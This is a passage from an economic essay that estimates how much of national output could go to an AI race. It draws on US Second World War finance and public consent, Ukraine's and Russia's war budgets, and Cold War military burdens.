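Taxes could rise further than the table suggests. Federal revenue rose by about 14 points of GDP between 1940 and 1944, and the same rise today would bring it to about 31 percent. State and local taxes would bring the total to around 40 percent of GDP, which is less than France collects. However, France spends most of its revenue on benefits and services for its taxpayers, and voters would probably be less willing to pay for data centres.

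Borrowing would be more expensive than in the 1940s. If an AI race added 62 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, as the war did, debt would reach 162 percent of GDP. At the wartime interest rate cap of 2.5 percent, interest would cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. At 4.8 percent, which the 10-year Treasury yield has recently reached, it would cost nearly 8 percent. The debt ratio would probably rise by more than 62 points, because nominal GDP more than doubled between 1940 and 1946, which held the ratio down, and is unlikely to do so again.

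### Is debt a tight limit?

People who think so point to how quickly interest costs can grow. The debt ratio changes each year by roughly

primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

where the primary deficit is the deficit without interest. When debt equals GDP, every percentage point by which the interest rate exceeds growth adds a point of GDP to the debt each year. In 1940 it would have added less than half a point. Jared Bernstein, who was President Biden's chief economist, used to think that the debt was manageable as long as growth exceeded the interest rate. He tells Krugman (2026), in *Jared Bernstein on Debt*, that he became more worried a few years ago, as the gap between them narrowed.

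Lenders can also react faster than they could in the 1940s. Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026) reports that the Treasury had to refinance $9.7 trillion of debt in fiscal 2026, so higher rates soon affect a large part of what it owes. Foreign investors held about a quarter of all Treasury debt in 2021, up from less than 1 percent in 1945, and American savers can now put their money abroad. AI companies are borrowing from the same markets, and their bond sales are on course to roughly double this year. The International Monetary Fund has warned that investors no longer pay a premium for the safety of Treasury debt, according to The Next Web's *The US government and the AI industry are both betting on debt* (2026).

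Others think these fears are exaggerated. The economist Paul Krugman has argued that stabilizing the debt ratio would require cutting the deficit by only 2.1 percent of GDP, or about $600 billion a year. The Cato Institute is not reassured, and doubts that such a cut would be politically easy. But a country willing to put 40 percent of its output into AI could surely also manage a cut of that size.

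A more radical view, known as modern monetary theory, is that debt in a country's own currency places no financial limit on its government. National Affairs' *Does the Debt Matter?* attributes to some on the left the argument that a government that can print as many dollars as it needs never has to default. Modern monetary theorists think the supply of labour and materials limits a government, and that it has spent too much when prices start to rise. They see taxes mainly as a way to stop private buyers from competing for the same resources.

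The Second World War supports much of this view. The United States did not run out of lenders, because its central bank stood ready to buy the debt. Kuznets and his colleagues found that supplies of copper, machine tools and labour set the limits. But even on this view, a government has less freedom than it might seem. With unemployment at 4 percent, a large AI programme would push up prices almost at once. Without growth or more imports, putting 40 percent of GDP into AI would mean cutting consumption by about a third. Even if the government printed the money, it would have to bring about that cut through taxes, compulsory saving, rationing or inflation.

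High debt limits spending less than the supply of real resources does, but it makes one wartime method harder to repeat. In 1942 the US government could borrow at low interest rates because people had few other uses for their money. It would probably have to cap interest rates again and stop savers from moving money abroad to do the same now. Congress could pass such laws within a few months if it were frightened enough, but people would notice the effect on their savings much sooner than Americans in the 1940s noticed that inflation was reducing the value of their bonds.

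## Why people and firms accepted it

Americans could have resisted the measures that paid for the war. Voters could have thrown out a government that taxed them too heavily, workers could have gone on strike, and companies could have turned down contracts. Yet the United States put 42 percent of its output into the war in 1943, three years after nine in ten Americans had opposed fighting at all.

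### Opinion and spending before the attack

The table sets Mark Harrison's yearly military burdens beside events and opinion polls.

| Year | Military burden, percent | Events | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1 | Germany invades Poland | 8% want to declare war on Germany (September) |
| 1940 | 2 | France falls; Congress passes a draft | 7% want to declare war on Germany (May) |
| 1941 | 11 | Lend-Lease begins; Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | 19% would vote to enter the war (April); 97% approve of war on Japan (December) |
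| 1942 | 31 | Factories stop making civilian cars | About 17 million people oppose the war in some way (spring) |
| 1943 | 42 | Coal miners strike | – |
| 1944 | 42 | Allies invade France | 73% would refuse a peace offer from Hitler (end of December) |

Americans wanted stronger defences long before they wanted to fight. In 1935 polls reported in Albion Alumni's *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*, 74 percent wanted to spend more on the air force, but 71 percent opposed joining other nations to stop an aggressor. In September 1939, the polling firm Gallup found that 58 percent supported selling aircraft and other war materials to Britain and France, while 84 percent opposed sending American forces.

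The German advance through Western Europe in the spring of 1940 made Americans more willing to pay for defense. Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941* reports that 86 percent approved of Roosevelt's request for another $1 billion for the armed forces, and 76 percent said they would pay a special tax for it, as did 74 percent of people on low incomes. But $1 billion was only about 1 percent of GDP. Americans were evenly split on requiring every able-bodied 20-year-old to serve for a year, and 59 percent of men in their twenties opposed it. Support for a draft grew over the summer, and in September Congress passed the country's first in peacetime.

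The change by June 1940 was that an Allied defeat looked likely. The polls suggest that people had not become much more afraid of what Germany would do if it won. Excluding the undecided, 62 percent thought in September 1939 that Germany would eventually attack the United States if the Allies lost, and 65 percent thought so in June 1940. Only 15 percent thought American forces were strong enough to keep the country safe. Fewer people also thought that entering the First World War had been a mistake. Gallup's column *Voters say* (1941) reports that the share fell from 59 percent in November 1939 to 39 percent in December 1940.

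By January 1941, 68 percent of Americans approved of lending or leasing war materials to Britain, and 60 percent thought it more important to help Britain win than to stay out of the war, but only 12 percent would have voted to enter it. Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from these seemingly contradictory answers. *Historians and the isolationists* (Rauchway, 2025) attributes most of the difference to the wording of the question. Throughout 1941, large majorities said they would vote to stay out, while about 65 percent said that defeating Germany mattered more than staying out, even at the risk of war. In November, 70 percent said they would support war if the country's leaders and military advisers said it was the only way to defeat Germany.

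Both sets of answers are believable, because someone can prefer peace and still accept war if the alternative is a German victory. The second set is better evidence about spending, because Congress could buy weapons without deciding to use them.

Congress had agreed to far more military spending than the burdens of 1940 and 1941 suggest. Robert Higgs writes for the Future of Freedom Foundation that it gave the War Department alone $36 billion between the middle of 1940 and late 1941. That was more than a quarter of a year's output. Much of the money was still unspent in December 1941 because firms first had to build or convert factories. The burden would therefore have kept rising in 1942 even without an attack. Nobody can say how far, since the money was meant to last several years and did not commit Congress to a burden anywhere near 40 percent.

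### What Pearl Harbor changed

On December 7, 1941, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and four days later Germany declared war on the United States. The military burden rose from 11 percent in 1941 to 31 percent in 1942.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues in his book *In Time of War* that the attack on Pearl Harbor did not significantly alter public opinion. In his view, political leaders had already increased support for intervention by the way they described the war. Some of Gallup's figures fit this. From the summer of 1941, at least two-thirds of Americans were willing to risk war to stop Japan from becoming stronger, and in late November 52 percent expected war with Japan soon.

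But being willing to risk a war is much weaker than being willing to vote for one, and the attack on Pearl Harbor turned the first into the second within days. It also changed what the government could do. Roosevelt had tried four agencies for managing war production before the attack, and *Industrial Mobilization* judges that all of them failed. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, an official history, concludes that highly centralized direction of the economy was not possible until the attack. So even if Berinsky is right about attitudes, the attack probably allowed spending to rise much faster.

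Berinsky's wider theory is that public support for a war depends on whether political leaders agree about it. Most people know few facts about a war and take their cue from politicians they trust. Voters of both parties therefore hear the same message when the leaders of both parties support the war, but they split when the leaders disagree, and those who follow politics most closely split the furthest. *Assuming the costs of war* (Berinsky, 2007) finds little evidence for the usual view that people weigh a war's costs against its benefits, so that support falls as casualties mount.

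Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* show that in January 1941, well-informed Americans divided over helping Britain according to whether they approved of Roosevelt. In March 1943, his well-informed supporters and opponents leaned the same way on a different question, whether to join an international organization after the war, so the two polls are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

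Better evidence comes from a poll taken during the Battle of the Bulge, the German counterattack in the winter of 1944–45, in which the United States suffered an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 casualties. Even if Hitler offered peace and gave up his conquests, 73 percent of Americans preferred to fight on until the German army was completely defeated. Berinsky found, in an analysis published on the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006), that 78 percent of Roosevelt's voters and 73 percent of his opponent's wanted to fight on. The parties were much further apart on the Iraq War in early 2006, when almost 80 percent of Republicans and barely 20 percent of Democrats supported it.

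This is good evidence that the parties agreed, but people may still have been weighing costs and benefits. In the same poll, 86 percent saw no chance of losing the war in Europe, and casualties are easier to accept when victory looks close. It is also unclear why the leaders agreed. According to the summary of Berinsky's article on the politics site Good Authority, battlefield events can still matter by affecting leaders' calculations. Republican leaders had opposed Roosevelt's policy until Japan attacked, then supported it almost immediately. Their agreement may have been the main way the threat produced public support, so treating it as a wholly separate cause would be a mistake.

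### Sharing the burden fairly

Top income tax rates never exceeded 10 percent before 1914, according to an interview with the political scientist Kenneth Scheve in Stanford News (2016). Countries that mobilized mass armies in the First World War raised their top rates above 70 percent, and some went above 90 percent in the Second.

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage use two centuries of tax rates in twenty countries to argue that heavy wartime taxes on the rich were a way to compensate for unequal sacrifice, rather than simply a response to governments' need for money. A state fighting a mass war conscripts people but not capital, and the owners of capital then profit from selling to the state. Heavy taxes on the rich offset some of that advantage. This "compensatory argument" can persuade people who would normally want everyone to pay the same rate, because the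 government itself has treated citizens unequally. The older argument that the rich can afford to pay more had been around since the sixteenth century without producing such rates.

They find that neither democracy nor high inequality explains the increases well. The need for money does not fully explain them either, because average government revenue in these countries rose from 20 percent of GDP in 1950 to 43 percent by the end of the century while top tax rates fell.

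The Cato Institute's review of *Taxing the Rich* accepts the link between mass war and high top tax rates but finds the evidence about motives weak. That criticism seems fair, because a government that suddenly needs a lot of money will tax the people who have it, whatever anyone thinks is fair. The United States had the draft and very high taxes on large incomes and war profits at the same time, so we cannot tell whether Americans would have accepted the draft without the taxes.

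Americans did not share the burdens of the war anywhere near equally. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, cites an estimate that industrial profits rose by 120 percent after tax, while wages rose by 50 percent before tax and prices by 20 percent. If fairness helped to secure consent, rough fairness was enough. Todd Harrison, the defence analyst, adds that suspicion of war profiteers has arisen in nearly every American war, so the high profits of the 1940s do not show that the public was unusually tolerant of them.

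### A temporary effort, with jobs

Americans also had good reason to think the sacrifice would end. Todd Harrison writes that the United States had cut its forces drastically after every major war. After the First World War they shrank from 2.9 million people to about 250,000.

The 1940 draft law required men to serve for one year. In August 1941, the House of Representatives approved Roosevelt's request to keep them longer by 203 votes to 202, so people evidently cared about the time limit. But within a week of Pearl Harbor, Congress extended service until six months after the end of the war, with little opposition. Once the country was under attack, people would accept a commitment with no fixed end date if they could picture the event that would end it.

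The war also created jobs. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, after more than a decade of depression. A man who left a relief job for a shipyard might pay income tax for the first time, but he paid it out of a new wage. Many people therefore gained from war production early on, even if they later found little to buy in the shops.

Economic slack made the American effort easier, but it was not what made the effort possible. Britain had less slack, and British consumers cut their spending by about 15 percent. Britain still kept its military burden above 50 percent for four years, which jobs cannot explain.

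### How the government brought in firms

Many companies did not want war work at first. When *Fortune* magazine surveyed business executives in October 1940, 77 percent had reservations about it because they thought Roosevelt's administration was hostile to business. Executives also worried that a tank factory would be worth little if the government, its only customer, stopped buying.

The government took over most of this risk. Under a normal contract, a firm names a price in advance and loses money if its costs turn out higher. It was hard to name a price for weapons that nobody had mass-produced and that the army kept redesigning. Under the arrangement that became most common, according to Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II*, the government paid the firm's costs plus a fixed fee. If a job was expected to cost $1 million and the agreed fee was $60,000, a firm whose costs rose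 to $1.2 million would get back the $1.2 million and still earn $60,000. A fee of 6 percent would have risen to $72,000 and rewarded the firm for overspending, which is why the rules banned percentage fees. A fixed fee removed that reward but still gave the firm little reason to keep costs down.

Firms also needed cash to get started. A June 1940 law let the government pay up to 30 percent of a contract's price in advance and negotiate some contracts without competitive bids. After Pearl Harbor, officials could skip bidding and most other safeguards. Congress later let them renegotiate prices if a job had cost less than expected.

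Tax write-offs encouraged firms to build plants of their own. A firm normally deducts the cost of a factory from its taxable profits over the factory's useful life. From 1940 it could deduct the cost of an approved defence plant over five years. For a $10 million factory with a 20-year life, the yearly deduction rose from $500,000 to $2 million. With the excess profits tax at 90 percent, a $2 million deduction could save up to $1.8 million in tax. Over five years, a very profitable firm might recover most of the factory's cost and would still own it.

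Where this was not enough, the government built the plant itself. Higgs puts its spending on industrial facilities at more than $17 billion, two-thirds of all such investment during the war. Private companies ran most of these plants, usually with an option to buy them afterwards. Just 26 firms used half of them by value. Higgs, a critic of the whole system, cites returns on net worth of 22 percent for the largest contractors and 49 percent for smaller ones. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, defended the principle, saying that in a capitalist country "you have got to let business make money out of the process".

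The government offered firms generous terms, but it could also compel them by law. The 1940 draft law also let the president require a factory to fill military orders before any others, and take over the plant if its owners refused. Further laws let the government allocate scarce materials. Officials could tell a copper producer whom to supply and how much, or forbid a factory to make inessential goods. They used these powers to set the priority ratings and metal rations of 1942 and 1943.

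Most of the government's plant seizures were over labour disputes. It seldom had to seize a plant from an unwilling owner, because it controlled what other work the owner could take. In February 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars. A carmaker then had idle assembly lines, no right to buy steel for cars, and an offer to build tanks with its costs covered. One cannot tell from its acceptance how much was due to patriotism, profit or the lack of any other business.

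### Strikes, black markets and other limits

High support in polls meant more in the 1940s than it does for a distant war fought by volunteers. *In Time of War*, a Times Higher Education review of Berinsky's book, observes that supporting the war meant complying with the draft, buying bonds or taking a job in a war plant. People did these things in huge numbers, though the draft was compulsory and they faced considerable social pressure to buy bonds.

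Gropman quotes surveys from the spring of 1942 suggesting that about 17 million Americans opposed the war "in one way or another", which would be roughly a fifth of adults. Only a few months earlier, 97 percent had approved of declaring war on Japan.

Union leaders promised after Pearl Harbor not to strike. In return, a government board settled disputes, and in 1942 it limited most general wage rises to 15 percent above the level of January 1941. Living costs kept rising, and by early 1943 strikes and threats of strikes were spreading. About half a million coal miners walked out that year. Roosevelt had the government take over the mines, and Congress overrode his veto to pass a law making it a crime to encourage a strike in a plant under government control. The miners still won higher pay. Strikes took up well under 1 percent of working time during the war, so they did little harm to total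 output. But they show that workers would not accept falling living standards while profits rose.

Some people resisted rationing more quietly, by trading on the black market. Inspectors could not watch millions of small purchases, and buyers and sellers both gained by ignoring the rules. A family could buy war bonds and also pay extra for meat without coupons. Illegal trade leaves few records, so nobody knows how large it was, which is one reason economists still disagree about wartime consumption.

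Congress also refused some of Roosevelt's requests. When he asked for more than $10 billion in new taxes for 1944, it voted about $2 billion and overrode his veto. It never passed the law he wanted to direct civilians into war jobs. Both refusals came when the military burden was at its peak and victory looked likely. Nearly everyone agreed on winning the war, but they agreed much less on who should pay for it, and these disputes might have grown serious if the government had tried to take 50 or 55 percent of output.

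### Democracies and dictatorships

In 1943 the average military burden, the share of the economy devoted to war, was about 49 percent both for the four authoritarian powers and for the two democracies, Britain and the United States. The dictatorships did not average more even though they could ban strikes and shoot black marketeers. Averages of so few countries mean little, but the authoritarian burdens ranged from 21 percent in Italy to 70 percent in Germany, so dictatorship did not guarantee a high burden. The German figure includes what Germany took from its neighbours.

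Mark Harrison considers two older explanations for these differences. One was nearness to the fighting, which was supposed to stir national feeling and make people accept a heavier burden, and the other was central planning. Both came from comparing the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and fit all three equally well. The Soviet Union was nearest to the front, had the most centralized economy and carried the heaviest burden, while the United States came last on all three.

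Harrison rejects both explanations because neither fits the other powers. Italy's burden stayed flat or fell as the front line moved onto its own soil. Japan's was still fairly low in 1943, although the Pacific war had turned against it. Japan also centralized its economic planning and raised its burden only when it was too late. The Soviet burden peaked amid what he calls an "administrative shambles", before proper planning had resumed. Germany mobilized early despite constant infighting among its officials. Harrison finds that any slack in Germany's economy in the first years of the war was in wasteful military industry and not in household consumption, contrary to historians' earlier view that the Nazi leaders had spared civilians.

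Harrison's explanation is that a country had to keep its whole economy working under extreme stress, with food reaching the towns and coal reaching the factories. Italy and Japan could not do this once they lost their imports. The Soviet Union managed it through national feeling as well as coercion. In his later study of both world wars, Harrison allows that nearness to the war may still affect how *fast* a burden rises.

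This explanation allows for various forms of consent. No government relied on force or willingness alone. Britain, a democracy, directed workers into war jobs and conscripted women, which the United States never did. The Soviet government relied on terror, but also on the determination of many of its people to resist an invader who was killing them.

Before the war, German and Japanese leaders did not expect their richer enemies to mobilize very vigorously. They were wrong about Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which is a reason to be cautious about confident forecasts of what a modern public would tolerate.

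### Which conditions were necessary

A condition cannot be necessary if some country reached 40 percent without it. Jobs for the unemployed helped but were not necessary, since Britain did without most of that benefit. High profits also seem unnecessary, because Britain taxed excess profits at 100 percent and the Soviet Union had no private arms firms. Fairness may be necessary in a democracy, but it was not necessary everywhere, unless one thinks the Soviet system was fair. The only two democracies in the group both combined a draft with very high taxes on the rich, so neither case shows what happens without these policies.

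Leaders agreed on the effort in every country where military spending passed 40 percent, but in the dictatorships this meant little more than that the regime had silenced its opponents. In democracies, such agreement looks close to necessary, though the evidence is again only two cases. No country kept up such a burden for more than a few years, so it is untested whether people would accept it without expecting it to be temporary.

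Being at war is the most plausible explanation for why people and firms accepted such high military spending. The United States reached 11 percent in 1941, when it was at war for only the last few weeks of the year. The Soviet Union spent 17 percent in 1940, the year before Germany invaded. Germany spent 23 percent in 1939, including four months of fighting. Countries spent 40 percent or more only after they had entered a major war. But Italy was at war for three years and never got near that level, so being at war was not sufficient.

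Even this conclusion is tentative, because there are only six countries to compare, and five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations. In the United States, the attack on Pearl Harbor, the agreement between the parties and the strongest legal powers over industry all came within about four months, so no one can separate their effects. The American record does include a short period when most people thought Germany was dangerous and wanted it beaten, before the country was fighting. That period resembles an AI race more than 1943 does. Military spending reached 11 percent of output during it and was still rising when Japan attacked. The same share of today's output would be about $3.6 trillion a year.

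## Wars and arms races since 1945

Ukraine is the only country since 1945 whose military spending has credibly reached the American wartime share of GDP. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose database of military spending goes back to 1949, puts Ukraine's share at 40 percent in 2025, up from 34 percent the year before (SIPRI 2026). The older figures below are from Todd Harrison, who based his estimated maximum of 35 to 45 percent partly on them.

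| Country and year | Military burden, percent of GDP | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40 | Resisting a Russian invasion |
| Ukraine, 2023 | 37 | Resisting a Russian invasion |
| Eritrea, 1999 | 34 | At war with Ethiopia |
| Israel, 1975 | 30 | Rearming after the war of 1973 |
| United States, Korean War | 14 | Fighting abroad and rearming against the Soviet Union |

Kuwait's 117 percent in 1991 is the highest figure in the database, but it is a poor guide to how much of its output an economy can divert to the military. Iraq occupied Kuwait until February of that year and set fire to its oil wells as it retreated, so the country produced very little. The figure also seems to include Kuwait's payments to the United States, which could come from its large investments abroad. If a country produces 10 units in a bad year and its government pays a foreign army 12 units from savings,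 its military burden is 120 percent even if none of its own workers made a weapon.

Israel in 1975 is the most interesting case for an AI race, because it was not fighting a major war that year. Egypt and Syria had nearly overwhelmed its defences two years earlier, and it was rearming in case they tried again. Much of the money went on American weapons, partly funded by US grants and loans. In 2025, when Israel fought in Gaza and against Iran, its burden was 7.8 percent.

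SIPRI's database also lacks a current figure for North Korea. The US government has estimated the country's military spending at more than 20 percent of GDP, although North Korea has fought no major war since 1953.

### Who pays for Ukraine's war

The table shows the Ukrainian central government's accounts for 2025. The dollar amounts come from the Kyiv School of Economics' *Fiscal Digest 2025* (2026), and the percentages use the finance ministry's GDP figure of $214 billion.

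| Ukraine, 2025 | $ billion | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 48.4 | 23 |
| Other domestic revenue | 7.6 | 4 |
| Net borrowing at home | 2.2 | 1 |
| Total from Ukraine | 58.2 | 27 |
| Foreign loans | 41.0 | 19 |
| Foreign grants | 13.1 | 6 |
| Donated military aid | 22.9 | 11 |
| Total from abroad | 77.0 | 36 |
| Spending on defence and security | 93.3 | 44 |
| All other spending | 38.1 | 18 |

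The foreign loans exclude $3.5 billion from a debt swap that brought in no cash. Funding exceeds spending by about $4 billion, most of which presumably went to repaying older foreign loans. The table's figure for defence and security is higher than SIPRI's 40 percent because it covers a wider range of services and includes donated equipment. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council (NSDC), which also uses a broad definition, puts the figure at 43 percent.

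Ukraine's Ministry of Finance says that foreign money covers social and humanitarian needs and all domestic money goes to defence. But the way the government assigns the funds doesn't show how much of the war Ukraine pays for itself, because a foreign loan that covers a teacher's salary frees tax revenue for a soldier's.

So the war burden Ukraine could carry without aid depends on how much civilian spending it would give up. If all foreign support stopped and the government kept paying for pensions, schools and interest, it would have about $20 billion left for the war, or 9 percent of GDP. If it stopped all civilian spending, it could put the whole $58 billion into the war, or 27 percent of GDP. The ministry's *Report on State Debt and State-Guaranteed Debt Management Results for 2025* gives slightly lower figures for the general fund, the main part of the budget, implying 8 percent and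 25 percent.

Neither extreme is a forecast. A government cut off from aid would raise taxes, print money and let some civilian services collapse, as governments did in the 1940s. The country's economy would probably shrink, since the ministry attributes much of Ukraine's recent growth to war spending and foreign support.

The national accounts are a second measure of how much comes from abroad. In 2025 Ukraine imported $56.7 billion more than it exported, a gap equal to 26 percent of GDP. It therefore had 126 units of goods and services to use for every 100 it produced. It used 40 for the war and 86 for everything else. Without the extra 26, keeping 86 for everything else would have left only 14 percent of GDP for the war.

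Ukraine's output in 2025 was about 21 percent lower than in 2021, while its war spending had risen by roughly 27 percent of 2021 GDP. Higher net imports covered about two-thirds of that rise. Consumption, investment and civil government together shrank by about 30 percent, close to the one-third cut that Britain made between 1939 and 1943. The 30 percent figure is rough because it combines growth at constant prices with shares at current prices, and the fall per person was smaller because millions of people had left.

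Ukrainians have sacrificed about as much as the British did in the Second World War, and have needed more outside help than any of that war's main powers. Allied supplies to the Soviet Union came to about a tenth of its output. Because Ukraine's burden of 40 percent relies on net imports of 26 percent, it is poor evidence for what the United States could do alone.

### Ukraine's taxes and loans

The United States paid for most of the Second World War by borrowing, mainly from its own citizens and banks. Ukraine raised only 1 percent of GDP by borrowing at home in 2025. It sold $13.9 billion of domestic bonds, but nearly all of that went to repaying old ones. Domestic borrowing is expensive for Ukraine, with its central bank's interest rate at 15.5 percent, while foreign loans to the general fund cost an average of 0.7 percent.

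Foreign loans are cheap for Ukraine because it does not have to service many of them. SIPRI reports that the largest source of outside support in 2025, at $37.9 billion, was a lending scheme set up by the G7. The lenders expect to recover their money from the income on Russian assets that Western governments have frozen. Even so, Ukraine's government debt has risen from 43 percent of GDP in 2021 to 98 percent.

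Tax increases have helped. The government raised its military levy on incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent and extended it to small traders, and revenue from the levy and income tax together rose by 45 percent in 2025. But soldiers paid 56 percent of all income tax. Because the state pays their wages, taxing them makes both tax revenue and military spending look larger than they are.

Ukraine's draft budget for 2027 shows how hard it is to go further. h.ua's *Уряд схвалив доопрацьований проєкт бюджету-2027* (2026) reports that the revised draft puts 43 percent of GDP into security and defence. It leaves €70 billion of needs unfunded, even after counting confirmed programmes and military aid agreed in advance. Yet the government dropped planned increases in VAT and excise duties that would have raised 67 billion hryvnias, or about $1.5 billion. Parliament is due to vote on the draft on December 9.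 After nearly five years of full-scale war, the government is still looking mostly to foreign lenders to close the gap. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Ukraina planlegger rekordhøye forsvarsutgifter i 2027* reports that the government wants another $53 billion from them in 2027.

The European Union has agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, which Ukraine must repay only if Russia pays reparations. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) found that the civilian part of Ukraine's 2026 budget depended entirely on foreign support.

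### Russia spends more at a fifth of the burden

Russia spent about $190 billion on its military in 2025, more than twice as much as Ukraine, but this was only 7.5 percent of Russia's GDP. By SIPRI's figures, the Russian economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, so Ukraine would have to spend about 90 percent of its GDP to match Russia.

The share of GDP a country spends on its military depends heavily on the size of its enemy. Two rivals of equal size can match each other at 5 percent of GDP or at 40 percent, and neither has to go higher unless the other does. A much smaller country may have to spend close to its limit just to compete. Similarly, a small state that feared for its survival might spend a larger share of GDP on AI than the United States or China ever would, and still buy far fewer chips.

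Russia could also choose how much to commit, since it started the war and no one was about to conquer it. It has not tried to come close to the Soviet burden of the 1940s. Even so, military spending took a fifth of its government budget in 2025, the most SIPRI has recorded for Russia, and civilians are starting to pay more of the cost. NV's *Russian Duma approves 2027–29 budget with record military spending* (2026) reports that the military will get 17.1 trillion roubles in 2027, a third more than the 2026 budget allowed, while spending on housing and utilities will fall by 8 percent and social support by 6 percent. The 2027 military budget is about $208 billion at current exchange rates, or around 8 percent of Russia's 2025 GDP.

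### How the United States rearmed in 1950

The Cold War is the closest precedent for a race between great powers that never fought each other directly. After 1945, US military spending fell from about 40 percent of GDP to about 5 percent by fiscal 1950. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials expected, and that autumn the Communists took control of mainland China. President Truman ordered a review of American strategy in January 1950.

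The result was a secret policy paper, NSC-68, which reached Truman in April. Its main author was Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department. It argued that the Soviet Union aimed to dominate the world and might have enough bombs by 1954 for a devastating surprise attack. It presented the arms race as a matter of survival and called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength.

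NSC-68 used the same wartime comparison that AI writers now use. The United States was then spending about 6 percent of its output on the military. NSC-68 noted that in an emergency the country could devote more than half of its output to military spending, foreign aid and investment combined, as it had in the Second World War. It also cited the economy's rapid growth during that war and suggested that rearmament might not lower living standards.

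NSC 68 did not include a cost estimate. Its drafters privately expected the programme to cost about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the $13 billion or so that Truman had planned for the military. After reading their warning, Truman did not approve the programme. He asked for cost estimates and kept to his plan for a small defence budget.

On June 25, 1950, North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions in September, and Congress more than tripled its planned military funding for that fiscal year. US defence spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to about 14 percent in 1953.

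Some of that increase paid for the fighting, but much of it went on forces in Europe, bombers and nuclear weapons, the build-up that NSC-68 had recommended. After the armistice in 1953, the burden settled at about 10 percent for the rest of the decade, twice its level before Korea. The invasion got the increase approved, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough to sustain most of it.

Senior officials had warned Truman in a paper in April 1950, but that had not been enough to raise military spending. The warning might have worked eventually, since the Soviet arsenal was growing and Truman had not rejected the paper outright. Nobody can know how high the military burden would have gone without the Korean War.

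President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, held military spending down. He expected the contest with the Soviet Union to last for decades and worried that too large a military would damage the economy it was supposed to protect. He relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large armies. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in missiles. An official panel, the Gaither committee, urged Eisenhower to spend tens of billions of dollars more over several years on missiles and fallout shelters. He rejected most of the increase, and military spending stayed at about 10 percent of GDP.

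### American and Soviet burdens

American figures for the Cold War are fairly reliable because they come from published budgets. The published Soviet defence budget left out most of the spending, so Western analysts had to estimate the total. The table gives averages by decade for the United States and approximate ranges for the Soviet Union, which are especially rough for the 1950s and 1960s.

| Decade | United States, percent of GDP | Soviet Union, Western estimates, percent of GNP |
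|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 10 | 10–15 |
| 1960s | 9 | 10–15 |
| 1970s | 6 | 11–15 |
| 1980s | 6 | 15–17 |

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used satellite photographs and other intelligence to work out how many tanks, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had, then estimated what they cost in roubles. In 1976 it concluded that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as it had thought, and its estimate of Soviet military spending rose from between 6 and 8 percent of GNP to between 11 and 13 percent. The estimate rose because the Soviet arms industry was less efficient than the agency had assumed, not because it had discovered new divisions or missiles.

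Some critics thought that even the new figures were much too low, and put military spending at 20 or 25 percent of Soviet output by the 1980s. They based this partly on the argument that if the CIA had overestimated Soviet output, as many economists came to believe, the same military spending was a larger share of the economy.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1990 that the military took about 18 percent of national income. The Soviet definition of national income left out depreciation and most services, so his figure would be nearer 13 percent of GNP. That is a little below the CIA's estimate, but even Gorbachev may not have had complete figures, because the Soviet state hid military costs in civilian budgets and set weapons prices by decree.

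The dispute is too wide to resolve here, but it does not matter much for an upper limit, because even the highest of these estimates is well below the 61 percent that the Soviet Union spent in 1942 and 1943. The Soviet government spent a far smaller share in four decades of rivalry than in the war, even though it could ban strikes, censor complaints and direct investment as it liked, and believed that it faced a hostile alliance with nuclear weapons.

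The relative size of the two economies explains much of the gap between the American and Soviet shares of output spent on the military. The CIA estimated Soviet output at about half of American output. An economy half the size has to spend 12 percent of its output to match American spending of 6 percent.

### What an arms race costs without a war

Most of the countries near the top of the list since 1945 spent between 30 and 40 percent of GDP while fighting on or near their own territory. US military spending during the Cold War peaked at 14 percent of GDP, during the Korean War. The St. Louis Fed points out that the US increases for Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War and the wars after 2001 were also small compared with the increase for the Second World War.

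States that fear a war but are not currently fighting one spend even less. China claims Taiwan and regularly holds military drills around it, but Taiwan spent 2.1 percent of GDP on its military in 2025. Its government has promised to aim for 5 percent by 2030, after President Trump called for 10 percent. China spent an estimated 1.7 percent in 2025 and the United States 3.1 percent. Among countries outside a major war, Algeria spent the largest share that year, 8.8 percent, which SIPRI attributes largely to its rivalry with Morocco.

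If an AI race follows this pattern, a great power that is not at war would spend at most 10 to 15 percent of GDP on *everything* it thought the race required. For the United States, that is between $3.3 trillion and $5 trillion a year. Reaching the upper half of the range would probably require a shock like the invasion of South Korea. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States spent an average of about 6 percent of GDP on its military, a share that would now be $2 trillion a year.

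US military spending averaged nearly 8 percent of GDP during the Cold War, but AI would get only part of a budget that size if the government also kept its army, navy and air force. The Brookings Institution estimated that nuclear weapons, including the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried them, accounted for 29 percent of US military spending between 1940 and 1996. Applying that share to the Cold War average puts nuclear spending at a little over 2 percent of GDP. Private companies already invest nearly as large a share of American GDP in AI.

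An AI race might well exceed these limits. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, a few thousand more warheads made little difference, so they had a reason to stop building them. A government would have no such reason if it believed that the first country with a more powerful AI would gain a permanent advantage. Eisenhower also held spending down because he was planning decades ahead. Leaders who thought a race would be over in three years could ignore damage that took ten years to appear, as governments did in the 1940s.

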